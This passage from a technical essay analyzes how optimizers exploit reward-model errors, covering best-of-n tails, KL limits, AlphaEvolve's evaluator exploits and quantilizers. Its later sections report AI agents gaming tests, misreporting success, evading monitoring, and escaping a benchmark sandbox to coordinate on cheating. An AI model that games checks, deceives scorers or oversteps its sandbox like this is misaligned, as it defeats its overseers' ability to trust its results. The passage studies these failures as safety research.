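If the tail is a power law that falls as 1/x^a, the estimate stays close to 1/a over a wide range of k, so a plot of the estimate against k levels off. For a normal or exponential tail, the estimate drifts toward zero as k covers a smaller share of the sample. Adding a constant to every score also changes the estimate, which is a problem for reward models because they learn only from comparisons between answers, so their zero point is arbitrary.

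### Random tokens and model-written text

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, OpenAssistant's 1.4-billion-parameter model and Starling 7B-alpha. They first scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. The OpenAssistant model's scores were approximately normal. Starling's were ambiguous. They were slightly skewed to the right, had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and included an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The Hill estimate for Starling was about 0.20 among the highest scores, which would correspond to a tail falling as 1/x⁵, but it fluctuated at lower scores.

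Llama 2 7B-chat then generated 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens, each starting from five random tokens. Starling's scores on these texts were skewed left and looked approximately normal, and the Hill estimate did not level off. The shape of the reward model's tails therefore differed between the two samplers, although the texts also differed in length. The model-written sample is more relevant because an optimizer that starts from a language model will almost never encounter a thousand random tokens.

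A sample of 16,000 texts gives good information about small sampling budgets and little about large ones. If 100 more texts were drawn the same way, the chance that the best of them would outscore every text in the original sample is 100/16,100, or about 0.6%. With 16,000 more texts, the chance is 50%.

### A direct search for high scores

Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for high-scoring texts. They ran Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a gradient-guided method, for 1,000 iterations on sequences of 133 tokens. The best sequence scored 2.2377.

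Llama 2 7B-chat gives this sequence a log-probability of about −1,340, which is a probability of roughly 10^−582. Best-of-n would essentially never draw it. A trained policy could in principle produce it, so Kwa and colleagues calculated what that would cost. If a policy writes the sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama, its KL divergence from Llama is approximately

0.01 · (log 0.01 + 1,339.70) = 13.35 nats.

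The paper gives the gain in average score as 0.01 · (2.2377 − 0.3329) = 0.02571, but that expression equals about 0.019. The stated result is correct if Llama's average score is −0.3329, so the paper probably omits a minus sign. The gain is tiny in either case, and under a KL penalty the change would be worthwhile only if the penalty strength β were below about 0.002.

A policy that keeps only the top-scoring 1.6 in a million of Llama's own answers also has a divergence of 13.35 nats. If the scores are roughly normal, its average score would be almost five standard deviations above Llama's. The sequence from the search therefore raises the score far less for the same divergence, and this search found nothing close to the enormous scores at low divergence that catastrophic Goodhart requires.

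A stronger search might find them, since Kwa and colleagues acknowledge they could not cover the whole space of token sequences, which they put at more than 10^2000. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models, which Gao and colleagues used, may have heavier-tailed errors than open ones.

An earlier post, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, reports that the highest scores found in two reward models, with about 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, were below 100. This is weak evidence about the shape of the tail, because every finite sample has a maximum. The post predicts that heavy tails are much more likely where the reward depends on real-world outcomes. For example, an agent that trades stocks for profit would have a heavy-tailed reward because financial returns are heavy-tailed.

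### Simulations with known error tails

In simulations, the researcher chooses the error distribution and knows every true value. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n selection with up to 65,536 draws, setting the standard deviation of true value to twice that of the error. With normal errors, the winner's true value kept rising as the number of draws increased. With lognormal or Student's t errors, it rose at first and then fell in all six combinations tested, and in five of them the decline began at around 100 to 1,000 draws. With errors from the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, selection never noticeably raised the winner's true value.

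Gui and colleagues tested all 162 combinations of three distributions of true value, nine kinds of noise and six levels of correlation between score and true value. For each combination, they simulated 20,000 sets of 512 candidates and recorded whether best-of-n kept improving, leveled off or declined.

When true value was uniformly distributed, 24 of the 54 cells showed a clear decline, all with Student's t noise of 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. Another 20 kept improving up to 512 candidates, and 10 leveled off or were unclear. The number of declines rose to 28 when true value was either right or wrong, and fell to 17 when it was normally distributed. Whether the same noise causes a decline within 512 candidates can therefore depend on how true value is distributed.

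A more accurate evaluator delayed the decline and made it smaller. For the heaviest-tailed noise, increasing the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 raised the best budget from 12 candidates to 32 and reduced the later loss from about 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of true value. With 6 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, the best budget was 128 candidates and the loss was only 0.02 standard deviations.

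Kwa and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning would find a heavy-tailed error they had planted. They treated an ordinary reward model's score as the true value and added the error, which depended on how often a text contained the word "the". They then trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, on the sum. The training software adjusted the KL penalty to aim for a set divergence.

Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text but used "the" more often than usual. Later its answers were largely that one word, and the score passed one billion. Training can therefore find a heavy-tailed error despite a KL penalty, at least when the error is easy to approach in small steps. The resulting policy was plainly abnormal, unlike the nearly undetectable policies in the theorem. Kwa and colleagues note that clipping the rewards would have prevented this outcome, and they do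 not claim it is inevitable.

### Correctness of the highest-scoring answers

Gui and colleagues used PPE, a public dataset, for their main test on real reward models. It has about 500 prompts for each of five kinds of task: competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, multiple-choice questions from many subjects, Python programming, and following precise instructions. Each prompt has 32 answers, written by four language models. Thirteen reward models scored the answers, which gives 65 combinations of task and reward model.

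In each combination, Gui and colleagues compared the four highest-scoring answers to a prompt with the average answer. The top four were correct less often than average in only six combinations, all of them on the programming task, MBPP+:

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Top four compared with average | Best n | Accuracy lost from best n to n = 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eurus 7B | 54% | −1.4 points | 2 | 5.9 points |
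| Skywork Llama 8B | 51% | −2.8 points | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Nemotron 340B | 48% | −6.8 points | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46% | −3.9 points | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2 7B | 45% | −11.4 points | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling 7B | 39% | −15.7 points | 1 | 16.5 points |

For the second and fourth rows, correcting for the number of tests leaves only weak evidence that a smaller n is better. Whether the failures are confined to programming depends slightly on the cutoff, because one reward model also fails on the science questions when the cutoff is the top two answers instead of the top four.

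The overrated programs are common in the reference distribution, and an optimizer reaches them almost immediately. Four of the six models rank a wrong program above a correct one more often than not, so with those models even best-of-2 does worse than a random choice.

Kwa and colleagues had tested the same reward model, Starling 7B, on Llama's text, where its scores looked light-tailed. The two results concern different texts, so they do not contradict each other. But they show that light-tailed scores on one kind of text guarantee little about selection on another.

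The overrated programs, meaning the incorrect ones among the top four, were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and slightly more likely to run without syntax errors, define the requested function and document it. They were 13 percentage points less likely to contain examples or checks. Gui and colleagues present these as correlations and do not claim that the reward models respond to these features.

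The dataset also allows a test of whether error can be inferred from score tails. Gui and colleagues split each combination's prompts into two halves, used one half to choose a smaller n where the top answers looked bad, and checked on the other half whether this helped. The smaller n clearly helped in 9 of 130 tests. They then rated how well different measurements identified these cases, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The correctness of the top four answers got 0.98 and the share of pairs ranked correctly got 0.97, which is not a statistically clear difference. The spread of the highest scores, which ignores correctness, got 0.36, no better than chance.

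### The same answers in a different format

In a second experiment, Gui and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems (MATH-500) and 1,319 grade-school problems (GSM8K). Four reward models scored every answer twice, once with the question and once without it.

No reward model showed a statistically clear decline in accuracy on either set when the question was included. When it was omitted, only Tulu-3 8B did, on MATH-500. Accuracy there peaked at 4 samples and fell by 6.0 percentage points by 256 samples (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8).

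The obvious explanation is that Tulu could not judge an answer without the question. To test it, Gui and colleagues replaced each question with the words "Question omitted" in brackets, and in another run paired each answer with the wrong question:

| What Tulu saw | Pairs ranked correctly | Top 1% compared with average | Best n | Accuracy lost by n = 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question and answer | 74% | +5.4 points | 64 | 0.5 points (unclear) |
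| Answer only | 58% | −3.1 points | 4 | 6.0 points |
| Placeholder and answer | 70% | +4.9 points | 96 | 0.8 points (unclear) |
| Wrong question and answer | 61% | +2.3 points | 16 | 1.0 points (unclear) |

The decline nearly disappears when a placeholder replaces the missing question, so the question's absence cannot be the whole explanation. The answer-only format also presented the answer as the user's message instead of the assistant's reply, and this unfamiliar layout may have caused much of the decline. The top-scoring answers in that format were less likely than the rest to mark a final result. They were also shorter, so a simple preference for longer answers does not explain the failure either.

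For a reward model, the state therefore includes the conversation format and the answer's text. Changing the format without changing any answer can produce inputs on which the evaluator gives its highest scores to worse answers.

### Competition between correct and incorrect answers

Best-of-n returns a correct answer only if the highest score among the correct answers exceeds the highest score among the incorrect ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyzes selection as a comparison between these two maximums.

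Suppose the scores of correct answers are normal with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and those of incorrect answers are normal with mean μw and standard deviation σw. The largest of n draws from a normal distribution is approximately its mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations. Correct answers usually have the higher mean, which gives them the advantage at small n. If incorrect answers have the larger spread, their maximum rises faster, and it catches up when

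μc + σc · √(2 log n) = μw + σw · √(2 log n).

Solving for n gives the crossover

n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

This requires no heavy tails. It is a form of the result that Gaussian noise causes harm when it is largest on bad states.

To see how often real scores fit this pattern, Yano and colleagues used an existing dataset of mathematics, formal proof and programming problems, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. They scored the answers with six highly ranked reward models and reported average statistics for three sets of answers. Correct answers had the higher mean in all 18 combinations of reward model and answer set, and incorrect answers had the larger variance in 16. When they broke the results down by problem, both conditions held in about 71% of cases.

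The reward model RAMO, scoring Llama 3 8B's answers to grade-school problems, gives a worked value. The means are −2.8 for correct answers and −4.0 for incorrect ones, and the variances are 0.49 and 1.4, so the standard deviations are 0.70 and 1.18. Then

n* = exp(1.2² / (2 · 0.48²)) ≈ 22.

This number is very uncertain. Rounding in the published means and variances alone allows values from about 10 to 56. The approximation for the maximum is also poor at small n, and with the exact expected maximums the crossover comes at nearly 100 answers of each kind. Yano and colleagues describe n* as a rough scale, not the best number of draws.

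For other combinations, the crossover is irrelevant in practice. When the reward model Skywork Qwen3-8B scores Pythia 12B's answers to competition problems, the two variances are 19 and 20, and the formula gives an n* above 10^80.

The normal distribution fits only moderately well. It was an acceptable fit to RAMO's scores for correct answers by Pythia 12B on 47% of the problems, compared with 81% for a skewed version of Student's t. In the RAMO example above, the scores of both correct and incorrect answers are skewed toward low values. Much of the extra variance among incorrect answers may therefore come from answers with very low scores, which are never selected. A formula based on variance would then predict an earlier crossover than the one that actually occurs.

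Average accuracy across all problems generally kept rising even at large budgets. With Skywork Qwen3-8B, it rose from 33.5% at 32 draws to 39.5% at 8,192. But on the problems that Yano and colleagues classify as reward hacking, accuracy rose from 15.7% to 16.2% at 256 draws and then fell to 4.9% at 8,192.

The figures at 8,192 draws call for some caution because the simulations drew from a pool of only 10,000 answers per problem. Most runs selected the same few top-scoring answers, so accuracy on each problem depended on whether those few happened to be correct.

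### Tails that differ between prompts and writers

A single tail estimate for a reward model also hides differences between prompts. *Best-of-Tails* measured these differences on 500 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for testing assistants, with 1,024 answers to each. Its selection rule adapts to the tail of each prompt's scores.

The paper describes each tail by a number κ, defined so that an answer scores within u of the maximum score of 1 with a probability of about u^(1/κ). At κ = 0.1, about one answer in 1,000 scores above 0.5, while at κ = 0.5 one in four does. A high κ therefore means that high scores are common, but no score can exceed 1, so these estimates are not comparable with those of Kwa and colleagues.

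The estimates of κ varied widely across prompts, with high scores very rare on some and plentiful on others. Each estimate used only the 32 highest scores, so sampling noise alone would make it vary by about 18% if the model of the tail is right. *Best-of-Tails* warns that the estimates become unreliable with fewer than 50 answers per prompt, or when the scores form several separate clusters.

Separate tests in the same paper measured correctness, using language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. As best-of-n drew more answers, up to 1,024, accuracy typically began to fall while the reward model's score kept rising. Gui and colleagues saw no clear decline up to 256 answers when the reward model received the question. The larger number of answers may explain part of the difference, but the language models and most of the reward models also differed.

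In all six programming failures that Gui and colleagues found, the top answers were better than average for some of the four language models and worse for others. The opposite results for Eurus 7B on programs by Llama and Claude fit this pattern.

All these measurements on real reward models used answers from a fixed language model. Reinforcement learning changes the language model, so its answers gradually come from a different distribution than the one used to measure the tail.

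## What changes when the optimizer becomes stronger

An optimizer can become stronger in at least five ways. It may draw more samples, move further from its reference distribution, use the evaluator's feedback to guide its search, store exploits it has found, or have a more capable generator (the model or program that proposes candidates). Each change affects reach differently. The table shows these effects for a bad state that has a reference probability of about one in a million and scores higher than every other state.

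| What grows | Effect on reach | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of samples | Rises at most in proportion to the samples | 0.0064% with 64 draws, 0.1% with 1,000 |
| Permitted move | The worst case rises quickly, but the direction of the move matters | At most 9.5% at 1 nat, 76% at 10 nats |
| Feedback | Depends on whether scores rise on the way to the bad state | Between 0.002% and 100% with 21 evaluations |
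| Memory | One discovery affects every later task | 64 or about 984,000 bad selections in a million requests |
| Generator | The state's own probability changes | 0.0064% or 6.2% with 64 draws, if the state becomes 1,000 times as likely |

Real systems often gain several of these at once.

### More samples

Drawing more samples can also make the optimizer less likely to reach a bad state, if some good states score higher. Suppose a bad text has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing on each draw, and the evaluator overrates it just enough to place it above 99% of draws. Best-of-n is most likely to select this text at around 100 draws, where it does so about 0.0037% of the time. At 1,000 draws the figure falls to about 0.000004%, because the candidates nearly always include a higher-scoring text. More sampling therefore screens out most moderately overrated texts, and the remaining risk comes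 from errors at the very top of the score range.

### A larger permitted move

Gao and colleagues provided the standard measurements of what happens as a policy moves further from its starting point. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgment, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. They then optimized against the small models and let the large one score the results. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true score approximately follows

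d · (α − β · d) for best-of-n, and d · (α − β · log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. Both curves rise, peak and then fall. By these formulas, best-of-n loses its entire gain at four times the KL divergence of the peak, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times.

A policy usually moves further because it trains for longer. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove a limit on how much rare errors can affect policy-gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. Suppose that score and true value differ only on outputs with a total initial probability of q. Up to training time T, the policy then stays within ε of the one that training on the true value would have produced, provided that

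q ≤ 2ε / (Δ · e^(10·B²·T)).

Here ε limits how much the two policies can differ in the probability they give to any set of outputs, Δ is the largest error, and B is the largest size of the feature vectors that represent the outputs. If Δ = B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the guarantee covers errors rarer than about one in 1.1 million at T = 1, but only those rarer than about one in 24 billion at T = 2.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so errors that are much more common may also leave training unaffected, and for much longer. The theorem also assumes a simplified model with a single prompt and exact gradients. Shang and colleagues add that an error usually does little harm if the overrated output still scores below the initial average, because training then tends to make that output less likely.

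### Feedback that guides the search

In the earlier example of a bad string of 20 yes-or-no choices, suppose policy-gradient training adjusts the probability of each choice separately. If each choice that matches the bad string adds 1/20 to the score, the policy produces the bad string half the time after about 700 units of training time (learning rate multiplied by steps). If the full string scores 1 and every other string scores 0, reaching that rate takes about 240,000 units.

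AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses this kind of guidance with a language model as the generator. The language model rewrites some of the better-scoring programs found so far, an evaluator runs and scores the new versions, and the best go into the next round. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). It improved on the best known result in 23 and matched it in 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

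The search also exploited flaws in the evaluators. Some evaluators checked a condition, such as a function being positive, only at selected points, and others relied on unreliable answers from cheap language models. The clearest case was the first problem the team attempted. It concerns the overlap between a function f and a shifted copy of itself, measured by

the smallest value of ∫ f(x)·f(x+t) dx for t between 0 and 1, divided by (∫ |f(x)| dx)².

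Mathematicians had already proved that the highest possible ratio lies between 0.37 and 0.411, so a score well above 0.411 must be an error. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically from the function's values at a limited number of points, which can miss what happens between them. Georgiev and colleagues report that the search always eventually found a highly irregular function that exploited the numerical integration and got an impossibly high score.

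For several related problems, the team allowed only step functions, which are constant on intervals of equal width. A computer can calculate the relevant integrals of such functions exactly, apart from rounding. With this restriction, AlphaEvolve improved the previous bounds on all of these problems. In one, it used a function of 50,000 steps to raise a lower bound from 0.88922 to 0.961.

That function is also highly irregular. A strange appearance therefore doesn't distinguish an exploit from a discovery. The same kind of search can produce either, depending on how accurately the evaluator scores unusual states. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also uses AlphaEvolve, similarly notes that the search can range freely once the checker is correct, but the mathematician must still make sure that the score reflects the intended mathematics.

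### Memory of earlier exploits

Without memory, an optimizer has to find an exploit again for every task. The service in the earlier example runs best-of-64 a million times a day and selects an average of 64 bad answers. If it stores the first bad answer and the same trick works on every request, it finds the trick after about 15,600 requests on average, or 22 minutes, and uses it on all the remaining requests. The daily average then rises to about 984,000 bad answers.

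An optimizer can store an exploit in a model's weights, in a shared prompt or in a set of saved solutions. In most of its experiments, AlphaEvolve gave each new program the best construction found so far as a starting point. This speeds up genuine progress, but it would also make an undetected exploit the basis for later attempts. Wahi notes that a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of future answers, while a misleading explanation in a single conversation may affect only one answer. However, people can read a shared prompt and restore an earlier version.

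Agents can also share what they find. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents escaped from the sandbox of a cybersecurity benchmark and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. If one agent finds an exploit and the others can read about it, they can all use it, even if few would have found it on their own. The ring attack in Go spread in a similar way. A compute-intensive training run found it, and people then learned to play it by hand.

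### A more capable generator

A better generator changes the reference distribution. Excellent answers and exploits that were too rare to matter can both become common. In the next example, best-of-64 chooses among ordinary answers, good answers that outscore them, and bad answers that outscore both.

| Generator | Good answers per draw | Bad answers per draw | Selects a good answer | Selects a bad answer |
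| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker | 1% | 0.0001% | 47% | 0.0064% |
| Stronger, both kinds 10 times as likely | 10% | 0.001% | 99.8% | 0.064% |
| Stronger, bad answers 1,000 times as likely | 10% | 0.1% | 94% | 6.2% |

If good and bad answers both become ten times as likely, the change is worthwhile unless the harm from a bad answer is more than about 900 times the benefit from a good one. But good answers are then selected close to 100% of the time, which leaves little room for improvement, while bad answers can still be selected more often. A further improvement in the generator could therefore do net harm even if it made good and bad answers more likely by the same factor. This ceiling doesn't apply to tasks where answers can keep getting better.

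Results are mixed on whether a stronger optimizer exploits evaluator errors more. Gao and colleagues optimized language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger model gained less from optimization, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between the reward model's score and the true score was also nearly the same for both, so the larger model did not exploit the evaluator more in that test.

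Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained reinforcement learning agents on nine flawed reward functions across four simulated environments: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose management and the Atari game Riverraid. They made the agents more capable in several ways, including larger networks, longer training and finer control over actions. For five of the nine reward functions, more capable agents earned less true reward. In four of those five cases, the drop came with an abrupt change in the agent's behavior.

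In one of the traffic tasks, the agent controlled some of the cars where a ramp joins a highway, and the flawed reward was the average speed of all cars instead of their travel time. More capable agents learned to block the ramp. Highway traffic then moved quickly, which raised the average speed, but the cars on the ramp could not get through. A less capable agent has the same incentive but may not be able to coordinate the cars well enough to benefit from it, so its true reward gives little warning of the problem.

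AlphaEvolve's results show the benefits of a better generator. Georgiev and colleagues compared a cheap language model with one that cost about 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token. On a simple problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls. On a harder problem in finite geometry, it could not find the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that also used cheap ones occasionally, perhaps because the cheap models added variety.

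### Coding agents on impossible tests

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench*, a set of tasks in which cheating is the only way to get a high score. They took tasks that involve repairing real software from SWE-bench and shorter programming problems from LiveCodeBench, then changed the tests to contradict the written specification. A *one-off* change altered one expected result, and a *conflicting* change added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told agents to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so any program that passed had to violate the instructions.

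OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The SWE-bench agents worked with many files and had several tools, while the LiveCodeBench agents had no tools. A model's cheating rate can therefore vary greatly with its task and environment.

Zhong and colleagues found four methods of cheating. Agents edited the tests, redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded, recorded earlier calls so that a function could return different results for the same input, or wrote code that recognized a particular test. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 used all four regularly. Anthropic's Claude models mainly edited the tests, so making the tests read-only worked particularly well against Claude Opus 4.1.

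When agents could submit up to ten times and see which tests had failed, their average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and their cheating rate on the conflicting versions rose from 33% to 38%. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of feedback from that of extra attempts.

Models that did better on the original benchmarks generally cheated more, though Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. These rates do not apply to ordinary work, where a legitimate solution usually exists as an alternative to the exploit. In that setting, a more capable agent can cheat less because it needs a shortcut less often to pass.

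### Ability to cheat and disposition to cheat

An agent that finds an exploit may still not use it. Best-of-n always selects the highest-scoring output, but an agent trained to follow instructions may report a broken test instead of exploiting it. The probability that an agent reaches an exploit is the probability that it finds the exploit multiplied by the probability that it then uses it, and greater ability directly raises only the first.

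Changing the prompt can change how often a model cheats, even though its weights stay the same. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated up to 92% of the time with loose instructions, but 1% of the time when instructed to stop and point out any flawed tests. The change made no statistically significant difference to its results on the original tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, an option to stop and ask for human help reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

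*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test infrastructure. The benchmark in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable exploits in computer tasks to test whether prompts also prevent exploits they do not anticipate.

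Current models differ greatly in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. Its test of reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed score, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Faisal reports that the test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, and that it counts as cheating any tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing forbidden boundaries. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

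| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

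GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which are among the most capable public models, are near the top of this table. This is probably because they find more legitimate solutions and their training has made them less willing to cheat, rather than because they are worse than Gemini 3.8 Flash at finding exploits. The benchmark can't separate the effect of finding more legitimate solutions from that of being less willing to cheat.

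The small differences at the top mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better during the test than in real work. Even a rate of 0.8% would produce 8,000 cheating runs per million. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) analyzed 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misreporting of success in about 2% of them and severe evasion of monitoring in about 2%, with possible overlap.

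The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. CyberScoop reports that a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability in this work, and that researchers attribute the tendency to training and alignment methods. In ImpossibleBench, by contrast, more capable models generally cheated more. The difference may come from the tasks or the choice of models. Either way, capability and cheating do not seem to have a fixed relationship, and training a model against a flawed evaluator could make it more inclined to cheat without making it more capable.

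### Whether stronger optimization must eventually find a catastrophic error

For best-of-n, this claim holds under three conditions. The generator must give some catastrophic state a positive probability, that state must outscore every good one, and the number of draws must keep growing while the generator and evaluator stay the same. If each draw has a one-in-a-million chance of producing that state, the chance of selecting it passes 99% at about 4.6 million draws.

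Language models normally meet the first condition, but even then "eventually" may mean longer than any real optimizer will run. For example, Kwa and colleagues used direct search to find a sequence that has a probability of about 10^−582 under Llama 2.

The second condition can fail even when errors have no upper limit, for instance if they are independent of true value and normally distributed with equal spread. It also fails when the evaluator is exact on every state the optimizer may propose, as it nearly was for AlphaEvolve's step functions.

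The third condition fails if people repair the evaluator or something else makes the bad state less likely over time. Suppose the chance per draw starts at one in a million and halves after every 10,000 draws. The chance of ever drawing the state is then below 2%, however long the search continues. Guidance, memory and better generators can instead raise the chance per draw. The claim is therefore most plausible for a strong search against a fixed evaluator with an exploitable flaw, as in AlphaEvolve's first problem. It is much weaker for optimization in general.

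### Whether success at today's budgets shows that it will not

This claim requires that future states come from much the same distribution as the tested ones, that the number of draws not increase greatly, and that the optimizer gain no new source of guidance or memory. It can hold when only one kind of strength changes and the effect is smooth. Gao and colleagues fitted their best-of-n formula to results with up to about 1,000 draws, and it predicted the results at 60,000 draws well.

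Such an extrapolation can fail, as the abrupt changes found by Pan's group show. A curve measured below the threshold contains no examples of the strategy that appears above it. In Go, several years of strong play by KataGo did not reveal its weakness to the ring attack. Similarly, a developer who tests a model with ten times as many samples learns little about how it will behave with search guided by the evaluator, or with a shared memory.

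The apparent success must also be real, which is hard to establish with a flawed evaluator. Kouremetis cites earlier audits of Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, that found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successful ones. In the 2026 experiment, agents that weren't told not to cheat did so in 37.1% of successful runs. Their average pass rate was 41.5%, but they solved only 26.1% of the tasks legitimately. The studies used different models and conditions, so comparing them doesn't show how much cheating the earlier audits missed, but the 2026 results show that a high pass rate can include many runs that succeeded by cheating.

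## Methods that keep an optimizer away from evaluator errors

Engineers can protect an optimizer from evaluator errors by limiting how much more probable the optimizer makes any state, which works even if nobody knows where the errors are. They can also repair the evaluator on the states that the optimizer visits.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed the *quantilizer* as a replacement for an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action. A quantilizer starts with a reference distribution over actions, such as the actions a person could take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction f of the distribution, and picks at random from that part.

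Let p(s) be the reference probability of state s. The kept states have a total probability of f, so the quantilizer divides each of their probabilities by f to make them sum to 1, and gives every other state a probability of zero. Its probability P(s) is therefore never more than p(s)/f. If c(s) is the harm that state s causes, and no harm is negative, then

Σ P(s) · c(s) ≤ (1/f) · Σ p(s) · c(s).

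The expected harm of a choice from the top fraction f is at most 1/f times that of a reference draw. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the limits as 10 times for the top 10% and 100 times for the top 1%.

Suppose one action in a million would cause $1 billion of damage and the others would cause none. An action drawn from the reference distribution then causes $1,000 of damage on average. A quantilizer that samples from the top 1% causes at most $100,000 on average, because it takes the disastrous action at most 0.01% of the time. If the evaluator ranks that action first, an agent that always takes the top-scoring action will cause the full $1 billion.

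Best-of-100 also makes no action more than 100 times as probable as it is under the reference distribution, but it returns an action from the top 1% only 63% of the time, while the quantilizer always does. No other procedure with the same limit can have a higher expected score than the quantilizer, because the quantilizer gives the best actions as much probability as the limit allows. A limit on KL divergence protects much less, since another policy as far from the reference distribution as this quantilizer (4.6 nats) could take the disastrous action 38% of the time.

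A program can approximate the quantilizer by drawing 1,000 actions and choosing at random among the 10 that score highest. Drawing 10,000 and choosing at random among the best 100 gives the same limit on harm, whereas the limit in best-of-n rises with the number of samples.

A smaller f gives a higher score but a weaker guarantee. Let k be the evaluator's average overestimate on reference draws, counting underestimates as zero. By the same reasoning as for harm, the quantilizer's average overestimate is at most k/f. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and k is 0.001, the average true value is at least

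1 − f/2 − 0.001/f.

This guarantee is highest, at 0.955, when f is about 4.5%. It drops to about zero for a choice from the top 0.1%.

The guarantee is only as good as the reference distribution. If 2% of ordinary actions are disastrous, a quantilizer that chooses from the top 1% might choose a disastrous one every time. MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly when they make repeated choices and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

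Repeated choices are a problem because the factors can multiply. Ten choices from the top 10% can make a particular sequence of actions 10 billion times as probable as it was under the reference distribution. If the harms of the ten choices add up, the total is still at most ten times the reference harm. The larger factor matters when harm depends on the combination of choices, as when a series of individually harmless trades crashes a market.

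### A sample cap chosen on labeled answers

Best-of-n can make a state at most n times more probable, so the simplest safeguard is a smaller n. Gui and colleagues choose n with labeled data, using the split-half test described earlier. If the top four answers on one half of the prompts are correct less often than average, they lower n from 32 and measure the effect on the other half.

Across the 65 combinations of task and reward model, this cap raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points over best-of-32 (95% interval 0.19 to 1.68). In the six combinations where the top answers were worse than average, the gain averaged 9.24 points, which accounts for almost all of the overall gain.

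They compared the cap with a softer version of best-of-n, which picks at random but favors higher-ranked answers, and applied it to every combination. The softer version gained 9.16 points in the six bad cases but only 0.68 points overall, which implies an average loss of about 0.2 points in the other 59 combinations, where the reward model's ranking was more useful. The overall difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

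Gui and colleagues prove that if true value rises with score rank up to some point and then falls, the accuracy of best-of-n has at most one peak. The search for the best n can therefore stop at the first n where another draw no longer helps.

Lowering n from 32 to 2 also makes a one-in-a-million error about 16 times less likely to be chosen, but a test with 500 prompts would almost certainly not have revealed the error.

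### Inference-time pessimism

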